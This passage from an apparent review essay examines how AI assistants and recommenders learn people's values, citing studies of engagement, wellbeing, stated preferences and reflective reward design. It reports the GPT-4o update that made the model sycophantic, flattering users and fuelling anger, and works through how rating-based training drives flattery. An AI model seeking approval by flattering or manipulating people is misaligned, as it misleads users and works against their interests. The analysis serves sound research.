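*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) goes further in describing what an AI should record about people's values. It argues that preference data mix values with addictions, social pressure and fads. For instance, when someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, the data look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure.

They don't think plain English solves the problem. Suppose an assistant is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The instruction doesn't determine which of these is helpful.

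One alternative is a thick model of value, a structured description that limits what can count as a value and records how values support one another. Its proponents compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without determining what they say.

They also consider repairing preference data with meta-preferences, but object that every such repair relies on judgements from outside the preferences. This is a fair objection when deciding whether a higher-order preference has authority over a desire. But the woman's wish to be rid of her habit is her own, so the AI doesn't need an outside judgement to supply it.

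In one kind of thick model, a value is something a person pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice and cares about as more than a means to something else. Edelman and colleagues describe a study by Oliver Klingefjord and others in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some first answered that ChatGPT should, for example, tell her that the Bible forbids it. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience.

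Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value rather than another in a particular situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" to identify the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging for such a divisive question, but people can consider a procedure fair even if it doesn't find the right values. Turning the values into an assistant's answers was also a separate step.

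An interviewer using this method might ask the woman with the phone about evenings that went well. Suppose she says she notices whether she laughed with somebody and whether she woke up with energy for her work. The model would record both. It would probably leave out the pull of the next video because it is a craving rather than a value. The assistant might suggest sending one clip to her sister and then going to sleep.

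This is good advice if the interview has described her correctly. But the model never counted one side of her conflict, so the conflict is missing from the record. If she simply loves silly videos, the model may have left out an enjoyment that matters to her. Edelman and colleagues want a model that leaves open which values people hold, yet they give acquiring wealth as an example of something that one approach would exclude as merely a means. The grammar might have no way to represent a man's delight in getting rich for its own sake.

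Their treatment of changing values also helps only partly with the wired mother. They suggest that a new value can count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one, and losing interest in her children doesn't seem to correct anything. But they want improvement judged from the person's own perspective, and once the mother is wired, she may think her attachment to her children was the error.

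The main difference between Edelman and colleagues' proposal and the others is that it would change institutions as well as AI systems. If the woman's assistant closes the video app, the company still earns money from her attention and has a reason to make the app harder to close. Edelman and colleagues suggest that an AI intermediary could negotiate for thousands of users at once and pay companies according to how much they improve users' lives, judged by the users' own values. A company paid this way would gain from helping her sleep, but it would also gain from raising the measure of her improvement without improving her life. Edelman and colleagues list how to design measures that resist manipulation as an open question.

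Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal is largely descriptive, because it says what coherence between people, AI systems and institutions should look like but not how to train or control a system to produce it. Edelman and colleagues say thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. An engineer building the woman's assistant today could interview her about her evenings, but would still have to work out how the assistant should use her answers to decide between the next video and sleep.

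## What recommenders and AI assistants are trained to serve

The engineers behind the woman's video app can choose her next video without interviewing her. Their recommender, the software that makes the choice, learns from what she and similar users have watched, liked and shared. AI assistants learn partly from people's judgements of individual answers, usually made soon after reading them. These signals record behaviour or momentary approval. The table compares them with some other signals researchers have collected.

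| Signal | What it shows about her experience | What it shows about her endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, clicking or sharing | Little, because people also linger over things that upset them | Little, because a habit she regrets looks the same as one she is glad of |
| A thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers | Whether an answer pleased her when she read it | Little, unless she has had time to find out whether the answer was any good |
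| Saying she wants more posts like this one | Something, since people often want more of what they enjoy | More than a click does, but she is judging posts, not her own desires |
| The payment she would need to give up an app | Little, because she may value an app that lowers her mood | Little, because a craving she dislikes also raises the price |
| A survey of her recent mood | A good deal, if she remembers accurately | Nothing directly |
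| A time limit she sets for herself | Little | A good deal, though she may just have an early meeting |

### How a feed chooses the next video

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes how a typical social media feed works. Software removes posts that break the platform's rules and narrows the rest, perhaps millions, to about 500. It then scores each post by how engaging the user is likely to find it, and reorders the list so that, for example, one account doesn't fill the top. Brown quotes a simplified formula for scoring videos, which weights the probability of a like by 1, a comment by 3 and a share by 10, and expected viewing time by 4.

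The formula also subtracts points for probable clickbait, fake accounts and poor-quality news, so engagement isn't the platform's only target. But nothing in it represents the woman's mood or her wish to be rid of the habit.

Brown argues that behavioural signals can't reveal second-order desires. Suppose a man skips one video and watches a second for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed the second video and want more like it. It may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two. He may think it a waste of time and would rather see the first video, or something else. He may have watched it because he hated it, or stopped scrolling because his wife was talking to him. The recommender receives the same signal in every case and will probably show him more videos like the second.

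The example supports a slightly different point from Brown's, because all these explanations concern which videos the man wants to see, or whether he was watching at all, rather than which desires he wants to have. A better example, which Brown takes from the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar, is someone who falls for celebrity clickbait but would prefer not to be the kind of person who does, a preference her clicks don't show.

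Other behaviour can provide some evidence of that opinion. Brown cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. People who are content with their phone use have little reason to set such limits. But as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, interpreting the limits as a wish to be free of the habit still requires an assumption about how people make decisions.

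Recommenders can also help people form higher-order preferences. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. But people may also misread their feeds. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees posts aimed at conservative women, concludes that she must be behaving like one, and distances herself from her family. She might be seeing the posts only because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslim residents.

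As remedies, Brown proposes recommenders that explain their suggestions and let users control them through surveys, a choice of competing feeds, or conversation. But many people ignore the controls that platforms already offer. And if House had chosen everything she saw, she might never have come across the playlists that made her think.

### When longer sessions make people worse off

A company that wanted only to make its users happy might still misread their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away.

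Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. Each item has probability p of hooking the impulsive part, in which case she goes on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise her reflective part decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective part still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v to her on average. Every item also takes time that she could have spent on something else, worth W.

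On average, she wants 1/(1 − q) items and then watches p/(1 − p) more that she doesn't want. The expected value of a visit, after subtracting the value of her time, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected length of the session is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Her reflective part keeps her away if the value of a visit would be negative. In the table, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | Items she wants | Average session | Value to her |
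|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, p = 0 | 10 | 10 items | 10 |
| Holds her interest for longer, p = 0 | 14 | 14 items | 14 |
| Harder to stop watching, p = 0.8 | 10 | 14 items | 6 |
| Harder still, p = 0.9 | 10 | 19 items | 1 |
| Slightly harder again, p = 0.92 | 10 | She stays away | 0 |

A company that sees only the length of her sessions can't tell the second row from the third. If it keeps making its videos harder to stop watching, it will see engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quits.

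In this model, making content harder to stop watching can benefit her. Suppose more gripping videos are also better, so that v rises from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. With W and q as in the first row, the value of a visit peaks at about 14.7, when p is about 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. If the company maximises session length, it will push p to about 0.95 and sessions to nearly 30 items, and a visit will be worth nothing to her. Longer sessions go with more valuable visits up to a point, but the company can't tell from session lengths alone where that point is.

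Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective part's preferences as the person's actual preferences. They don't say whether v measures pleasure, endorsement or something else. A hedonist would object that any fun the woman gets from the extra items should count, even if she didn't decide to watch them. The model also assumes she can accurately predict what a visit will be worth. People who misjudge this might not quit when the model predicts they would.

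### What Twitter users felt and what they asked for

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

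The effects below are in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of answers about the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
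| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So the ranking suited their behaviour, but users said they only marginally preferred its choices overall, and its choices of political tweets went against their stated preferences. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to stated preferences, which is fair for political tweets but slightly too strong for the rest.

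The effect on experience is harder to summarise because the algorithm's tweets made readers both happier and angrier. Anger rose more, but people can enjoy some kinds of anger, and the survey didn't measure how pleasant each tweet was overall. Reactions to ten tweets also don't show how a person feels after months of using the platform.

In another analysis, which they hadn't planned, the researchers took about twenty tweets per user and kept the ten that the user most wanted to see. These made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's selection did, so stated preferences and good experience largely favoured the same tweets. But they also included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and about as many attacking those opponents. A reader might want to see such attacks and still wish, on reflection, that she were more open to her opponents, a wish that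 the question about wanting similar tweets couldn't detect. A larger pool might also have included civil tweets from opponents that she would have been glad to see.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform can compare the price they put on access with how access affects their mood. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), deactivating Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections raised people's reported wellbeing. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised. Afterwards, they used Facebook less and wanted less money to give it up than they would have without the break.

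*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, conducted before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and had agreed to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. The researchers randomly offered 27 percent of them $150 to stay away for six weeks and the others $25 to stay away for just the first week. The results therefore measure the effect of five additional weeks off the platform.

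After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD (p < 0.01), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result is less certain, because its p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.14 after correcting for the many outcomes the project tested.

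These effects are small. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 SD from psychological interventions. Participants spent most of the time they saved from Facebook, and all the time they saved from Instagram, on other phone apps, so the experiment mainly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps rather than with time off the phone. Participants also knew they were in an experiment and may have expected to feel better. The results may not apply to people who would have refused $25 a week.

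Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who treats a price as a measure of happiness. If a man wants $25 to give up Facebook for a week, an economist might infer that the week on Facebook is worth $25 to him, yet the average participant's mood improved slightly without it. The man could still be right to ask for $25, because he may care about following the news or keeping in touch with a cousin, apart from how Facebook affects his mood. The fall in valuations after the 2018 experiment suggests that some people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. But it could also mean that the break weakened their habit, and so changed their preferences instead of correcting a prediction.

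An AI trained to maximise mood would have a weak reason to steer the average participant away from Facebook, while one trained on prices would keep him there. Neither mood nor prices show whether he endorses his use of Facebook.

### Why ratings reward what pleases at once

Training assistants involves a similar problem to training recommenders. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which answers people will choose, and then train the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly.

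A common method gives each answer a score r, such that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60 percent of the time. The flattering answer then scores about 0.41 higher. Developers usually also penalise the assistant during training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the assistant originally flattered people half the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the policy that scores best after the penalty flatters them about 98 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of the judgements favoured the frank answer.

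*Positive Alignment* gives similar examples of how preferences and wellbeing can diverge. People may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. A student who gives a thumbs-up to an essay the assistant wrote for her may regret it when she has to write one in an exam, but by then the rating is already part of the training data.

According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, this kind of training also treats a deep moral commitment the same way as a surface-level preference. OpenAI told the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, an early assistant, to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but the training combined their judgements into a single reward.

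The same study analysed the principles for an AI that 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote in a survey. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and most other values were each below 25 percent. Some wanted truthful answers to cite sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views included. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked, which a choice between two answers can't express. These written principles are closer to endorsement than a thumbs-up is, but they aren't the result of long reflection, since the median participant finished the survey of about twenty questions in 13 minutes.

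### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that showed the effects of user approval on a large scale. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

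OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

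This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and several changes happened at once, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. It does show why a trial based on users' approval is a poor safeguard against an assistant that seeks approval, since both the trial and the new reward favoured answers that people liked at the time. It is also unclear whether the update improved people's experience. Someone may approve of an answer that fuels their anger and feel worse afterwards.

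The incident also shows how far a model's behaviour can depart from its developer's policy. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, had included an instruction against sycophancy since February 2025.

### What developers say they want

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published principles that reject engagement as a goal in itself. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement with it or reliance on it, and that technology can easily serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case relying on Claude is fine. But if they have said they want to improve their skills,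 Claude should take that into account.

Anthropic's test is close to a specification based on higher-order preferences, but it applies only to how people use the assistant, not to everything they want. It would allow the woman to rely on Claude to close her video app every night if she would endorse that reliance. It doesn't specify what Claude should do if she endorses the arrangement at breakfast but rejects it at midnight.

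In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it didn't want to hold people's attention, and cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether they did what they came to do. It also said it looked at whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, coming back is a better signal than staying, because the user's reflective part decides whether to visit. But people also open apps out of habit, so a user who returns every day may wish she didn't. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec to discourage its models from isolating people or fostering emotional reliance on the assistant.

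Such principles can influence training directly. In constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against written principles, and developers use the results as training data. A principle about endorsement can then affect an assistant even if nobody asks users what they endorse. But the model has to predict what a person would think on reflection, and its prediction may be wrong. The published principles describe what the companies intend, but they don't measure whether people who use the assistants feel better or later endorse how they used them.

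### Asking people to reflect first

A developer could also ask people to think before they judge an AI's behaviour. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that does this through conversation, described in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. A person sees a few varied examples of what an AI agent might do and explains her view of each. A language model then suggests features that seem to matter to her and others she might consider. She can accept or reject these suggestions and revise her earlier answers. Finally, she gives her view of the example on which the system's prediction is least certain. A language model uses the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new cases.

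In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo decided whether an agent picking apples in a small simulated orchard behaved respectfully towards others. In the second, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when every option might harm someone. The comparison system used examples and explanations but no reflective conversation.

| Study | With reflective conversation | Without it | Simple model trained on 30 of each person's judgements |
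|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour, 21 people | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Self-driving car, 9 people | 65% | 53% | 79% |

The percentages measure how accurately each system predicted people's judgements. In the first study, the score is adjusted so that guessing would give 50 percent. The advantage of the reflective conversation is fairly clear in the first study (p = 0.002) but uncertain in the second, where it is estimated at 12 percentage points but could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27. The conversations took about 16 to 18 minutes and used only four examples in the first study and six in the second. With more data, the simple model did much better on the self-driving car.

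People meant very different things by "respect". One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each used seven features. A single model trained on everyone's judgements did no better than guessing. This supports asking people individually about values that they interpret differently.

It is less clear that the conversations uncovered judgements people already held. Participants judged the test cases after talking to the system, and several said its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The system may therefore have predicted their answers better partly because it had influenced them. Blair and colleagues didn't check whether participants still held the same views a month later, and their task concerned an agent's conduct, not people's desires about their own desires. A similar conversation with the woman about her phone would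 be a more direct test.

### Flourishing as a target

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers should train AI to help people flourish as well as to avoid harm. An assistant can pass every safety test and still flatter people, distract them or leave them no wiser. The paper compares a better assistant to a doctor, whose role is to promote health, not just to prevent disease or follow a patient's instructions. The patient benefits from the doctor's greater knowledge but still makes the final decision.

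The paper also suggests that aiming at flourishing could prevent harms that developers haven't thought to list. As an analogy, it cites evidence that exercises from positive psychology, which studies what makes lives go well, can reduce psychiatric symptoms. That evidence doesn't show whether training an assistant to support understanding also makes it less likely to flatter people, but developers could test this.

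Its safeguard against paternalism is consent. A user may authorise an assistant to align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals, but the developer shouldn't choose those goals for her. Someone who just wants an assistant that follows instructions should be able to have one. This rule fits the woman who asks for help with her scrolling, but it gives less guidance about the man who is ashamed of his attraction, since he too would be authorising the assistant to serve his own goal.

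The paper treats pleasure, fulfilled desires, virtue and goods such as friendship as parts of flourishing that can reinforce one another. For example, virtues help people reach meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction. That is often true, but an assistant also needs guidance for cases like that of the widow, who can feel better only by giving up the grief she wants to have.

So far, training AI for flourishing is mostly a proposal. The paper recommends that developers start by writing tests for it, and says such tests are only beginning to appear. A developer could run a trial that gives some users an assistant that pursues their stated long-term goals and gives others one trained mainly on ratings. Researchers could ask both groups about their mood several times a day and, months later, whether they were glad about how they had used the assistant. They would also need to record what users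 wanted at the start, because an assistant that can change people's preferences can also change how they look back on using it.
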